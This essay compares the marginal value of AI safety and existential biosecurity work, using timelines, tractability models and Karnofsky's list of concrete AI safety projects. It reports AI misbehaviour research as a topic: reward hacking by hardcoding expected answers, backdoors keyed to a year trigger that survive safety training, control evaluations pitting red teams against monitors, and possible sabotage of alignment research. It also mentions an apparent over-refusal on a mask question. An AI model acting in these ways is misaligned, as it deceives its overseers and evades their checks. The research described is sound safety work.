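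In the narrow field of existential biological risk, though, the projects became clear before many workers arrived. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* attributes the shortage of workers mainly to a lack of good ways into the field and a public case for existential risk that wasn't very compelling. It blames the lack of ways in largely on the same fear of spreading dangerous information. A commenter on the 2022 list who worked in biosecurity cited figures for the effective altruism movement, to which many people in this debate belong. Of its highly engaged members, 18% worked on AI alignment and 4% on biosecurity. The commenter compared that ratio of 4.5 to 1 with the threefold gap between Toby Ord's estimates of the two risks, and concluded that more people should move to biosecurity. Cotra used much the same arithmetic in her post more than three years later.

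Snyder-Beattie and Alley drew a more cautious conclusion from their own list. They did not necessarily think that biosecurity should receive a substantially larger share of longtermist effort (work meant to protect the long-run future), because AI might be 10 to 100 times as important. By 2025 Snyder-Beattie thought AI was at most ten times as important. At the later ratio of 6.9 AI safety workers to each one in biosecurity, biosecurity would have to be about 1.5 times as tractable as AI safety to be an equal priority if AI were ten times as important, and about 15 times as tractable if AI were a hundred times as important. His case for moving people into biosecurity therefore became stronger partly because he had changed his estimate of the risks, not only because the projects had improved.

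### Whether AI safety has time to mature

The maturity argument also depends on good projects arriving before advanced AI does. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gave a careful account of which work to do early and which to leave until later.

Ord's main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may discover that the approach was wrong, that the greatest danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

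Other kinds of work are better done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner does more good. Training and better organisation help for longer if they come first, and so does growth, since an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord thought that course correction or growth could plausibly be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. Some research also has to proceed in stages, so adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start, though he was least certain how much this mattered.

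Disentangling is a form of course setting, so Ord's account supports the maturity argument. A young field with few specified projects may be doing the work it should. But Ord made exceptions for early projects that reveal whether a risk is credible or that win academic respect. He also warned that a movement would be extremely difficult to maintain if its work stayed too abstract for too long.

Ord could recommend patience because he expected to have decades. He cited a survey of experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. In March 2026, his own median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defined this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The definitions differ a little and the date has barely moved, but the time remaining has fallen to 12 years.

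Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, identified a reason for doing specific work sooner, which Ord later added to his essay as a major consideration. If advanced AI arrives early, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each of them will matter more. If it arrives late, today's researchers will account for only a small part of the total effort. Cotton-Barratt compared work that would help if AI came within 20 years ("soon") with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that ("later"):

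value of soon work / value of later work = (chance of soon / chance of later) × (usefulness of today's work if soon / usefulness if later) × (total work done by the deadline if later / total work done if soon)

The final term comes from logarithmic returns, under which an additional year of work adds less when the total is already large.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their medians were 0.22 for the first term, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely.

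That calculation assumes that work done today has no influence on how much work others do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt made the opposite assumption, that attention to each problem grows exponentially from the work already done. Adding 1% to past work then makes the total 1% higher at every later date, so the time remaining no longer matters. The ratio becomes the chance that AI arrives soon divided by the chance that it arrives later, multiplied by past work on later AI divided by past work on early AI. With medians of 0.22 for the first factor and 3 for the second, the ratio is 0.66, so work aimed at later AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early AI.

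These numbers are fragile because each quantity rests on between five and eight answers. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest answer for every term and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value and that people might be putting too little into preparing for early AI. He noted that people often prefer things that are close and concrete, which might already draw them towards that work. But he suspected that the fear of looking silly was stronger, because someone could seem to have wasted twenty years if AI did not come soon.

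Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved considerably earlier since 2015. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI early, has a median forecast of 2030 for systems at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Cotton-Barratt's dividing line of 2035 falls between that date and Ord's 2038. Replacing the old odds of 0.22 with even odds, with everything else unchanged, raises the first model's result to 15 and the second's to 3. Both results would favour preparing for early AI.

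But the other estimates have probably changed too. Ord now sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, and suspects that people already working on AI may be underrating projects that take five years or more. If past work on early AI now exceeds past work on later AI by three to one, the second model gives 0.33 at even odds. Building up the field for a later arrival would then do three times as much good as preparing for an early one.

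Short timelines therefore reduce the value of helping AI safety to mature, but they don't remove it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. Kokotajlo forecasts a 63% chance that expert-level AI will arrive before the next US presidential term ends in January 2033. By that forecast, work that produces results only at that date would keep about 37% of its value. If course setting were worth ten times as much as ordinary work, it would still be worth more after that discount. The factor of ten is Ord's guess, and nobody has measured it.

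The same forecasts make direct AI safety work more urgent for anyone who can already do it well, because few others will have time to contribute before an early deadline. That urgency applies much less to a generalist who would have to wait for someone else to specify the work, and who might do better to run a biosecurity project in the meantime. The experience would count as self-improvement under Ord's reasoning, but only if AI arrives late enough for the generalist to use what they learned.

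Short timelines affect biosecurity too. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that faster scientific progress would bring the dangerous period forward and leave less time to identify threats and respond. This favours defences that people can finish quickly, and even in Kokotajlo's forecast, most of the arrival dates fall after the end-of-2027 deadline for respirators. But Shulman thought advanced AI and robotics could make strong physical defences affordable, in which case the danger might also end sooner.

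Lifland asked whether Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% estimate of biological risk accounted for the possible arrival of superintelligence. Cotra replied that his numbers already allowed for his AI timelines, which were fairly short and broadly similar to her own. Adjusting his estimate again because AI may come soon would therefore count those timelines twice.

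## The case that AI safety now has concrete projects too

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thinks AI safety no longer has the shortage of well-specified projects conceded in the maturity argument. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said the field now had a great deal of "well-scoped object-level work". 80,000 Hours counted 39 projects he wanted to see happen, and he said he had mentioned only the ones he knew about.

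Karnofsky contrasted this with about 2016, when no AI system was capable enough to be worth experimenting on, so researchers mostly theorised. Nearly everyone else was raising awareness or building the community. His staff at Open Philanthropy funded this work but couldn't tell how it was going, so his praise for a colleague was only an opinion. By 2025, he said, someone in AI safety could have a manager and a task, and would find out whether what they were building worked.

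He claimed that the field has specified tasks and measurable outputs. He said some engineering problems "buy us some amount of risk reduction", which he thinks is worth having if it takes few resources, but he did not claim to know how much each output lowers the risk.

Karnofsky has a large personal interest in this subject. About six months before the interview, he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to advise it on preparing for risks from advanced AI. His wife is its president and a co-founder. Wiblin, who interviewed him, put the family's stake at tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about bias "totally legitimate" and said people shouldn't trust him in general. The stake is a stronger reason to doubt his view that Anthropic does good by competing at the frontier than to doubt that the projects exist. Outsiders can't easily check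 his view of Anthropic, but researchers publish much of the work on the projects, and other organisations pay for it.

### What happened to the problems of 2016

AI safety already had a list of "concrete" problems in the year Karnofsky was describing. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

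- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owners don't have time to check all its work.
- **Unsafe exploration:** it experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

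Nobody has fully solved any of these problems, but researchers can now run experiments on some of them using ordinary commercial models. In Karnofsky's example of reward hacking, someone asks a model to write an app, and the model writes the expected answers into the code, so the app seems to work when it doesn't. Researchers can change how they train the model and count how often it still cheats.

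Researchers working on scalable oversight have developed methods in which one AI criticises another's answers, or two AIs debate. In a guide to the research it wanted to fund, Open Philanthropy (2025) suggested testing these methods on the assumption that some of the AIs were trying to sabotage their developers. The guide gives less weight to mistakes, and the broken vase and the wet mop would mostly count as mistakes. For research on rule-breaking, Open Philanthropy asked for cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, because it expected mistakes to become rarer as models improved.

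The 2016 paper shows that researchers can state a problem clearly and still have little they can do about it. Much of the experimental work only became possible once models were capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways.

### Three projects from Karnofsky's list

In one group of projects, researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model, then try to detect or remove it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. For example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. A hidden behaviour like this, which appears only in response to a particular trigger, is called a backdoor.

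Hubinger's team found that the backdoors could survive standard safety training. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them, failed to remove the backdoors and sometimes made the problem worse. Other teams have since made progress on detecting or removing backdoors. Open Philanthropy compares such tests to a "challenge trial", in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. The tests produce a flawed model or a method of detecting the flaw. A detector succeeds if it catches the inputs that trigger the backdoor, even when the attacker had full control of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

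Researchers can also study how a flaw arises. Karnofsky described an experiment on reward hacking in which developers tell a model during training that cheating is fine, then tell it the opposite when they deploy it. This is meant to make training reinforce following instructions rather than doing something forbidden. He said this "apparently somewhat works". Researchers measure success by how much less the model cheats, but a lower count could also mean that it has become better at hiding the cheating. Karnofsky thinks today's models are unreliable enough for researchers to put some limits on that possibility. The count would be harder to trust with a more capable model.

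A second kind of project on his list is building classifiers, separate models that check what a user asks and what the main model answers, and stop the exchange if it would, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon. The task is to make them resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that a model generates from written rules about what to allow and block.

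A team can measure how often attackers get through, how many harmless questions the classifier blocks, and how much it adds to the cost of running the model. Blocking harmless questions matters because a classifier that blocked everything would stop every attack but make the model useless. Wiblin may have encountered a false alarm when he was asking Claude how N95 masks compared with surgical masks. It declined to answer a more detailed question, he thought because of its new pandemic safeguards. Karnofsky said this sounded unintended. Karnofsky also puts a lot of weight on cost, because other companies are more likely to adopt a cheap safeguard.

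The classifiers also had a fairly clear standard for success. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections the company intends to have for models with dangerous abilities. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic gave the classifiers priority and resources because it had to show that it met its own standard.

Karnofsky also wants developers to train AI systems to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks the first very powerful systems may be good at a fairly narrow range of things, so it could matter a great deal whether developers have trained them for alignment research or only for AI research in general. The trained model would be able to propose experiments, run them and interpret the results.

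How well people could grade this model's work depends on the task. If the model is asked to find a backdoor that researchers planted, the researchers already know the answer. If it invents a training method to reduce cheating, they can test the method on tasks the model has never seen. But if it proposes a new theory of why models deceive people, human experts would have to judge the theory without an answer key. They would also have to consider whether the model was sabotaging the research, and Karnofsky lists safeguards against such sabotage as a separate project.

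The benefit could still be enormous. As 80,000 Hours summarizes his view, AI systems about as capable as people could do "millions of person-years" of work in a few months. If so, AI safety might mature in months rather than decades, which would remove much of the worry that it won't be ready in time.

### What funders are asking for

Funders' calls for proposals help check Karnofsky's claim because they have to describe the work to people who might do it. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months in 2025, and more if it received enough good applications. It listed 21 research areas in five categories and asked applicants to begin with a 300-word expression of interest.

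Open Philanthropy gave detailed instructions for some of the areas. In a "control evaluation", a blue team builds safeguards around an AI system doing useful work, and a red team makes the system try to cause harm before the blue team can shut it down. One such safeguard is a monitor that checks code for deliberately planted flaws. Open Philanthropy told applicants to provide realistic tasks, the safeguards and a strong red team, but let them decide exactly what would count as winning.

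The instructions for "unlearning", or making a model forget dangerous information, are stricter still. The red team gets the model's weights and some of the facts that the model is supposed to have forgotten. It can then use any method to try to make the model recall other forgotten facts, which the team has not seen. If it succeeds, the model had only hidden the information. Open Philanthropy reported that existing methods "utterly fail" this kind of test. A newcomer could start work from this description and would find out if their method failed too. The guide also suggests a goal that is nearly a victory condition, which is to make a model that never helps anyone build a bomb, using a definition from earlier research.

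The UK government's AI Security Institute has also paid for research of this kind. In July 2025 it launched a fund with more than £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 per project.

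The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now states that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year. The institute expects to offer other academic grants. It has also offered smaller grants. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported a £5 million programme with the same limit per project.

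AI companies run programmes too. OpenAI is paying outside researchers to work on safety from September 2026 to February 2027. The seven priority areas include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that each fellow should produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. It's easy to check whether a fellow has produced a paper, but the work might not make anyone safer.

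These calls are good evidence that technical AI safety has specified tasks, though they aren't entirely independent of Karnofsky. He used to run Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic is one of the British fund's backers. Whether the tasks lower the risk depends on their results, which the calls give no evidence about.

Open-ended research also continues. The British fund supports work in fields including economics, cryptography and cognitive science. When OpenAI announced its contribution, it argued for exploring "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas", partly in case today's dominant methods stop working as AI advances (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*).

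*Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, an appendix to a list of research questions, leaves open which well-scoped alignment research is likely to be useful. It also includes the question of what result would deserve a $1 billion prize. Offering that prize would require a criterion for success in alignment as a whole, which is much harder to write than a test for one classifier.

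### Cotra's exception for technical work

Ajeya Cotra had already allowed for much of this when she complained that AI lacked straightforward work, "especially outside of technical safety." She probably knew about the 21 research areas, since she worked for the funder that had published them earlier that year. Technical job openings, such as building backdoor detectors, are also of little use to most of the generalists she was advising.

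Even if the contrast with biosecurity held only outside technical research, it would still matter a great deal, because about 500 of the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 count of AI safety workers were in governance, policy and advocacy.

Karnofsky partly agreed with Cotra about this work. He thought slightly too many people were going into policy, particularly at the US federal level, where they were poorly received. He also doubted that more public warnings about AI would achieve much at the margin. When he saw people in AI safety celebrating, he sometimes wondered whether they were pleased that the risk was falling or only that other people agreed with them.

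His answer for generalists was that AI organisations now need lawyers, security staff and operations managers. Five years earlier, he said, funders had most wanted people who could start an organisation from a vague idea, but now he would tell most people to look through the vacancies and find an employer they like. Biosecurity seems to be in nearly the opposite position, since Bakerlee's list consists of projects that still need a leader. A generalist who works best with a manager might therefore do more good in AI safety, while one who could found a respirator programme might do more in biosecurity. The value of taking a job also depends on who would have taken it otherwise.

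Karnofsky's list includes biosecurity. He thinks a decent share of the risk from AI comes from pandemics, and he recommended developing and stockpiling better masks. He never said the list was a reason to choose AI safety over biosecurity.

### Governance projects with a checkable end

Calls for proposals in AI governance are usually broader than the technical ones. An earlier call from Open Philanthropy covered six areas, including international governance, law and "strategic analysis". In 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. The call's headings include "Building leverage" and "Helping the great powers coordinate". It is much harder to tell when a country has built enough leverage than whether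 a detector has caught 90% of the triggers.

Proposals for advocacy have the same difficulty. *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, a review originally commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers advocacy on existential risk from AI and gives a theory of change and some pros and cons for each project idea. These can help a donor choose between ideas, but a theory of change explains why a project should work without providing a test that could show it had failed.

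Some governance work could have a clear end point, though. Karnofsky's model comes from farm animal welfare, where campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. The promises were public, and campaigners could later count how many companies had kept them. Karnofsky put the figure at about 50%, maybe more, and considers this the most successful programme Open Philanthropy has had. He suggests a similar approach for AI, where people would work out safeguards that a company could adopt without falling behind its competitors, then press companies to adopt them.

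A campaign to get five leading companies to adopt a particular classifier would have a clear end point. So would a campaign to get each of them to publish a model spec, a document setting out how its AI should behave, as OpenAI has done. But it's harder to tell how much risk a published document removes than to see how a hen benefits from leaving a cage.

A company's own safety policy can also set a target. Karnofsky said Anthropic's security team got more staff after telling the company it couldn't meet the Responsible Scaling Policy without them. Yet he now favours vaguer commitments, because the field changes too quickly for a policy that names specific controls. Staff may still feel bound by a vague commitment, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

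Anyone can check whether a legislature has passed a law, so a campaign for an AI law has a concrete goal, like Bakerlee's project to obtain binding restrictions on mirror life. The mirror-life campaign has a major advantage because scientists almost unanimously oppose making the organisms. Experts on AI disagree about which laws would help, and some think that popular proposals would do harm. Karnofsky also warned that calling for a policy doesn't reliably make it more likely. He believes that if Anthropic had supported a licensing system for AI, the company would have lost credibility without getting the system.

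Other projects on his list can be clearly completed, but their value is unknown. For example, a developer can let a model end a conversation, in case the model has interests that deserve protection, and can easily confirm that the feature works. Wiblin questioned whether work on AI welfare could be "highly tractable". Karnofsky replied that developers could learn a lot from trying such measures now and would probably be glad to have them later. But he also thinks there's a very good chance that nobody will ever know more than they do today about whether AI systems are conscious.

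Biosecurity has the same problem with its less technical projects, such as briefing officials or getting more journalists to cover the subject. Its advantage for generalists is therefore smaller than a comparison between respirators and AI policy suggests. But it can offer practical work that doesn't require skill in machine learning, such as buying masks or testing home-made cleanrooms.

For people who do have that skill, Karnofsky's claim could reverse the conclusion. If technical AI safety is now as tractable as biosecurity, the next researcher would do 1.8 times as much good (the earlier break-even figure) by staying in AI, assuming they were equally suited to both fields.

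## How uncertainty about difficulty affects marginal value

It is hard to tell whether technical AI safety is as tractable as biosecurity, because nobody knows how much work it would take to make advanced AI safe. Snyder-Beattie, by contrast, could put a price on 30 million respirators. But being able to price a project doesn't obviously make it more valuable. As Cold Takes' *Expected value* points out, a 1% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths is worth as much on average as preventing 10 for certain.

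Concreteness raises expected value only if it changes the average. It could if extra work on a problem of unknown difficulty is less likely to make a difference, or if people tend to overestimate the value of vague projects.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt examined the first possibility in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumed that each problem takes a certain amount of work to solve and that doing any less achieves nothing. With a problem like nuclear fusion, people may not know that amount even to within a factor of ten. His rough criterion for this uncertainty was that they wouldn't put more than a 30% chance on the amount falling in any one tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 units of work.

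He suggested spreading the uncertainty evenly on a log scale, so that the problem is as likely to need between 10 and 100 units as between 100 and 1,000. If x is the least work that could plausibly solve the problem and y is the most, then:

chance of success by the time people have done z units = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose y is ten thousand times x. The range then spans about 13.3 doublings, and the amount of work needed is equally likely to fall in each. Doubling the work adds log(2)/log(10,000), or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success, wherever in the range people start. Returns are therefore logarithmic, as assumed in the earlier break-even figures.

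Cotton-Barratt has since called this an "ignorance prior", meaning a starting point for people who know almost nothing about a problem's structure. Those who know more should depart from it. When COVID emerged, for example, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but going from $1 million to $2 million clearly wouldn't have solved the problem, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

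A research field contains many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argued that its total output should follow roughly the same pattern. He cited the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States followed a similar pattern. However, one study found that the number of first-rate contributors grew logarithmically only in mature fields. In young fields, it grew with the square root of the total number of contributors.

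This matters because both AI safety and existential biosecurity are young. Under logarithmic returns, the next person in AI safety is 6.9 times less productive because the field has 6.9 times as many workers. If both fields followed the same square-root curve, the next person would be only 2.6 times less productive. At the middle risk estimates, the same number of people would then have to solve 4.8 times as large a share of the problem in biosecurity as in AI safety for the fields to break even, up from 1.8 times. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure that counting contributors was a good way to measure progress, so the higher figure is speculative. But it shows how much the case for biosecurity depends on the value of an extra worker falling quickly as a field grows.

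### Projects of known cost

Cotton-Barratt contrasted these problems with projects that repeat a familiar task many times, such as distributing bednets against malaria. Each dollar buys about as many nets as the last, until everyone who needs a net has one.

The table compares two hypothetical projects that would do equal good if completed. One takes exactly 2,000 units of work. The other could take anything from 10 to 100,000, and nobody has completed it yet.

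| Units of work already done | Chance that the next unit solves the unknown problem | Share of the known project that the next unit completes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.022% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.004% | None, because it is finished |

At first, the next unit of work does more good on the problem of unknown difficulty, because that problem might turn out to be easy. By 1,000 units, the next one does much more good on the project of known difficulty, and after 2,000 that project is finished. So knowing how much work a project needs can count for or against it, depending on how much people have already done.

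The last column assumes that half of the known project delivers half the benefit, which isn't always true. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) gives the example of a railway, where each extra mile of track is worthless if the builders will stop before the end. A respirator stockpile falls between a railway and a supply of bednets. Each mask protects its wearer even if nobody buys another, but a power station can't run with a tenth of its staff. A donor who pays for the first tenth of a stockpile may therefore achieve much less than a tenth of the benefit, unless someone else pays for the rest.

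finm also shows that wider uncertainty can make extra work less valuable. If the difficulty of a problem could span eight orders of magnitude instead of four, the next doubling adds 3.8 percentage points instead of 7.5. But as Cotton-Barratt pointed out in reply, uncertainty can also make work more valuable. If people were certain that a problem needed ten times as much work as anyone would ever do, trying would be pointless. If they only suspected it, the problem might still be worth attempting.

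He added that extra work on such problems often brings a solution sooner rather than determining whether anyone ever finds one. A cure for a disease is still useful if it comes five years late. AI safety may be different, because a method for controlling dangerous systems has to be ready before those systems exist.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) takes a slightly different approach to the same question. Suppose p is the chance that things will go well anyway, and each unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by a fixed small amount, a. Then one unit raises p by about a × p(1 − p), which is largest when the odds are even. For people who don't know p, the average gain is:

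average gain = a × [m(1 − m) − v]

Here m is their average estimate of p, and v is the variance of their uncertainty about it. Someone certain that p is 50% can expect a gain of 0.25a. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 95% has the same average but can expect only 0.0475a, because the outcome is nearly settled in either case.

Forethought used this model to compare work on humanity's survival with work on making the future go very well if humanity survives. Uncertainty about difficulty cut the expected effect of work on making the future go very well by about 60%, which made work on survival look about twice as promising by comparison. Forethought advised people to prefer problems whose difficulty they know, other things being equal, but described a twofold change as small.

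A twofold change would be enough to reverse the choice between AI safety and biosecurity at the middle estimates. But Forethought didn't calculate a penalty for either field. It also warned that how much a unit of effort shifts the log-odds varies enormously between problems, and a difference there could easily outweigh the penalty.

### The hundredfold range

Thomas Kwa used logarithmic returns to argue that people exaggerate differences in tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts with a problem where doubling the resources gives a 10% chance of a solution. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks humanity could do far better than that even on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A single doubling would solve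 a problem ten times more tractable than the first, but people rarely find such a problem that is also important and neglected. Most problems worth discussing should therefore fall within a factor of ten on either side of his starting point.

Cotton-Barratt had reached a similar conclusion from his own model, in which the tractability of a problem is:

tractability = p / ln(y/z)

Here p is the chance that the problem is solved by the time y units of work are done, and z is the work done so far. Suppose two problems are solvable, one with at most ten times the work already done and the other with at most a million times. The first is only six times as tractable, because the logarithm of a million is six times the logarithm of ten. Kwa relied on Cotton-Barratt's case for logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt wrote the note that led to Forethought's model, so Kwa's agreement with that model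 isn't independent confirmation.

If Kwa is right, tractability can't make biosecurity the better choice for someone who believes that AI matters thousands of times more than biology. But Cotra's case only needs biosecurity to be about twice as tractable, which is well within a hundredfold range. Kwa's argument doesn't give any reason to think that biosecurity has this advantage, though.

He allowed several exceptions, including problems that nobody could solve even in theory and problems that nobody has a plan for solving. Another is a problem like a pile of rubbish in a yard, which the owner can pay people to haul away at roughly the same price per load until it is gone. A respirator stockpile has much the same structure, so the hundredfold range doesn't strictly apply to it, and it is better to ask how much risk each extra dollar removes.

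A commenter suggested that a very neglected field may have hidden obstacles. The commenter had investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and rejected it because there were no organisations to fund. Biosecurity's shortage of people who can run large projects may be a smaller obstacle of this kind. Unless someone fixes that shortage, the next dollar would achieve less than the field's small size suggests.

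### Whether alignment has a plan of attack

The mathematician Richard Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because "we do not have an attack". If nobody has an attack on AI alignment either, its tractability could be far below Kwa's range.

One commenter on Kwa's post thought it might, and quoted Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had described MIRI's view as "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". MIRI has worked on alignment since long before most of the field existed.

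The *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* called it "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. That could be true even if researchers had a plan of attack. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued that most proposals neglect what he considers the hard part, which is that a system's abilities may suddenly generalise to new situations while its alignment does not. But he also discussed proposals that he thought had some promise, and nobody could list similar proposals for teleportation.

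A reader of the 2024 update disputed even the claim about speed. The reader thought perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and many of them had similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless.

Cotton-Barratt's model supports this reply to some extent. A commenter on Kwa's post roughly estimated past alignment research at 100,000 hours, from 20 researchers working 1,000 hours a year for five years. If the remaining difficulty spans four orders of magnitude from there, four more doublings, to 1.6 million hours, would give about a 30% chance of success. At 1,000 hours a year each, the roughly 600 technical workers in the 2025 count could do the extra work in two and a half years. But if Soares is right that most of them are avoiding the hard part, most of their hours wouldn't count toward the total.

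Biosecurity was once in a similar position. In a comment on GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Amodei, who had supplied the post's mathematics, called biological warfare an enormous potential problem but thought it was too far off for people to do much about beyond certain basic precautions. He wrote that the question was "whether it's possible to address the problem at all", and that a detailed cost-effectiveness calculation wouldn't help until someone knew how. Fourteen years later, Snyder-Beattie had a biosecurity plan with deadlines, though alignment may be a harder problem.

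Someone who adopts MIRI's pessimism about tractability also has to accept its estimate of the risk, which is far higher than Cotra's 25%. A milder pessimism is compatible with her figure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe whatever anyone does, and a 15% chance of a catastrophe that more work could prevent. Only three-fifths of the AI risk is then preventable. But stopping a pandemic would do little for humanity's long-run survival in the 10% of cases where an AI catastrophe is unavoidable, so biosecurity loses a tenth of its value too. The break-even point falls from 1.8 to 1.2. Forethought's general rule for such cases is that when success depends on two things going right, someone working on one should assume that the other will go well.

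### Pulling uncertain estimates towards a prior

Karnofsky made a more direct case for concreteness in his 2011 post for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he cofounded. He argued that people should trust a vague estimate less than a well-grounded one, even if both are equally likely to be too high or too low.

He gave the example of choosing between a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would pick the second. They know that few restaurants deserve five stars, and three reviews aren't enough to show that this is one of them. The expectation they start with is called a prior. In Karnofsky's model, both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the adjusted estimate is:

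(prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) ÷ (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

Suppose the average project does 1 unit of good and the variance among projects is also 1. A careful study estimates that one project does 10 units, with an error variance of 1. The adjusted estimate is 5.5, halfway between the study's estimate and the prior mean of 1. A rougher study estimates that a second project does 20 units, with an error variance of 9. Its adjusted estimate is only 2.9, so the first project is better even though its unadjusted estimate is half as large.

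After adjusting for uncertainty, a larger estimate can end up lower than a smaller one. Karnofsky considered a prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an estimate whose standard error is as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of 10 then becomes 0.1, and an estimate of 100 becomes 0.01. He was responding partly to people who thought that "any imaginable probability of success" was enough to make charities working on human extinction the best ones. Cotra's 25% is far larger than the tiny probabilities that argument allows, but an estimate of how much the next researcher would reduce it could be very rough.

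Choosing makes the problem worse. Luke Muehlhauser explained in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that people who pick the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose ten projects are all worthless, and the estimates of their value have a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. With a standard error of 3, it will be about 4.6. A donor choosing from a list of both precise and imprecise estimates will therefore tend to pick a project with an imprecise one. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's post as an earlier response to the same problem, although Karnofsky didn't refer to the curse directly.

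### What the adjustment depends on

The results in these examples depend largely on the bell curve. With a mean and variance of 1, it implies that almost no projects do 10 units of good. Ord objected in the comments that the correct prior often isn't normal, or even log-normal (a bell curve on a log scale), and he thought it was neither in the extreme cases Karnofsky had in mind. Karnofsky replied that he found such a prior more reasonable in those cases than Ord did, and that most of his argument didn't depend on it.

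The size of the adjustment does depend on it, though. If the prior is log-normal with a median of 1, and the estimate's error is equally wide on the log scale, the adjusted median is the square root of the original estimate. An estimate of 100 becomes 10 and one of 10,000 becomes 100, so large estimates shrink a great deal but keep their order.

The spread of the prior matters too. Another commenter, David Barry, started from a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease could save a life for $100, and assumed this was among the best 5% of cases. If the cost-effectiveness of most charities spans four orders of magnitude, the typical charity spends about $4,500 per life. If it spans only one order, the typical charity spends about $260. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, argues that adjustments like his do not rule out giving to reduce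 existential risk.

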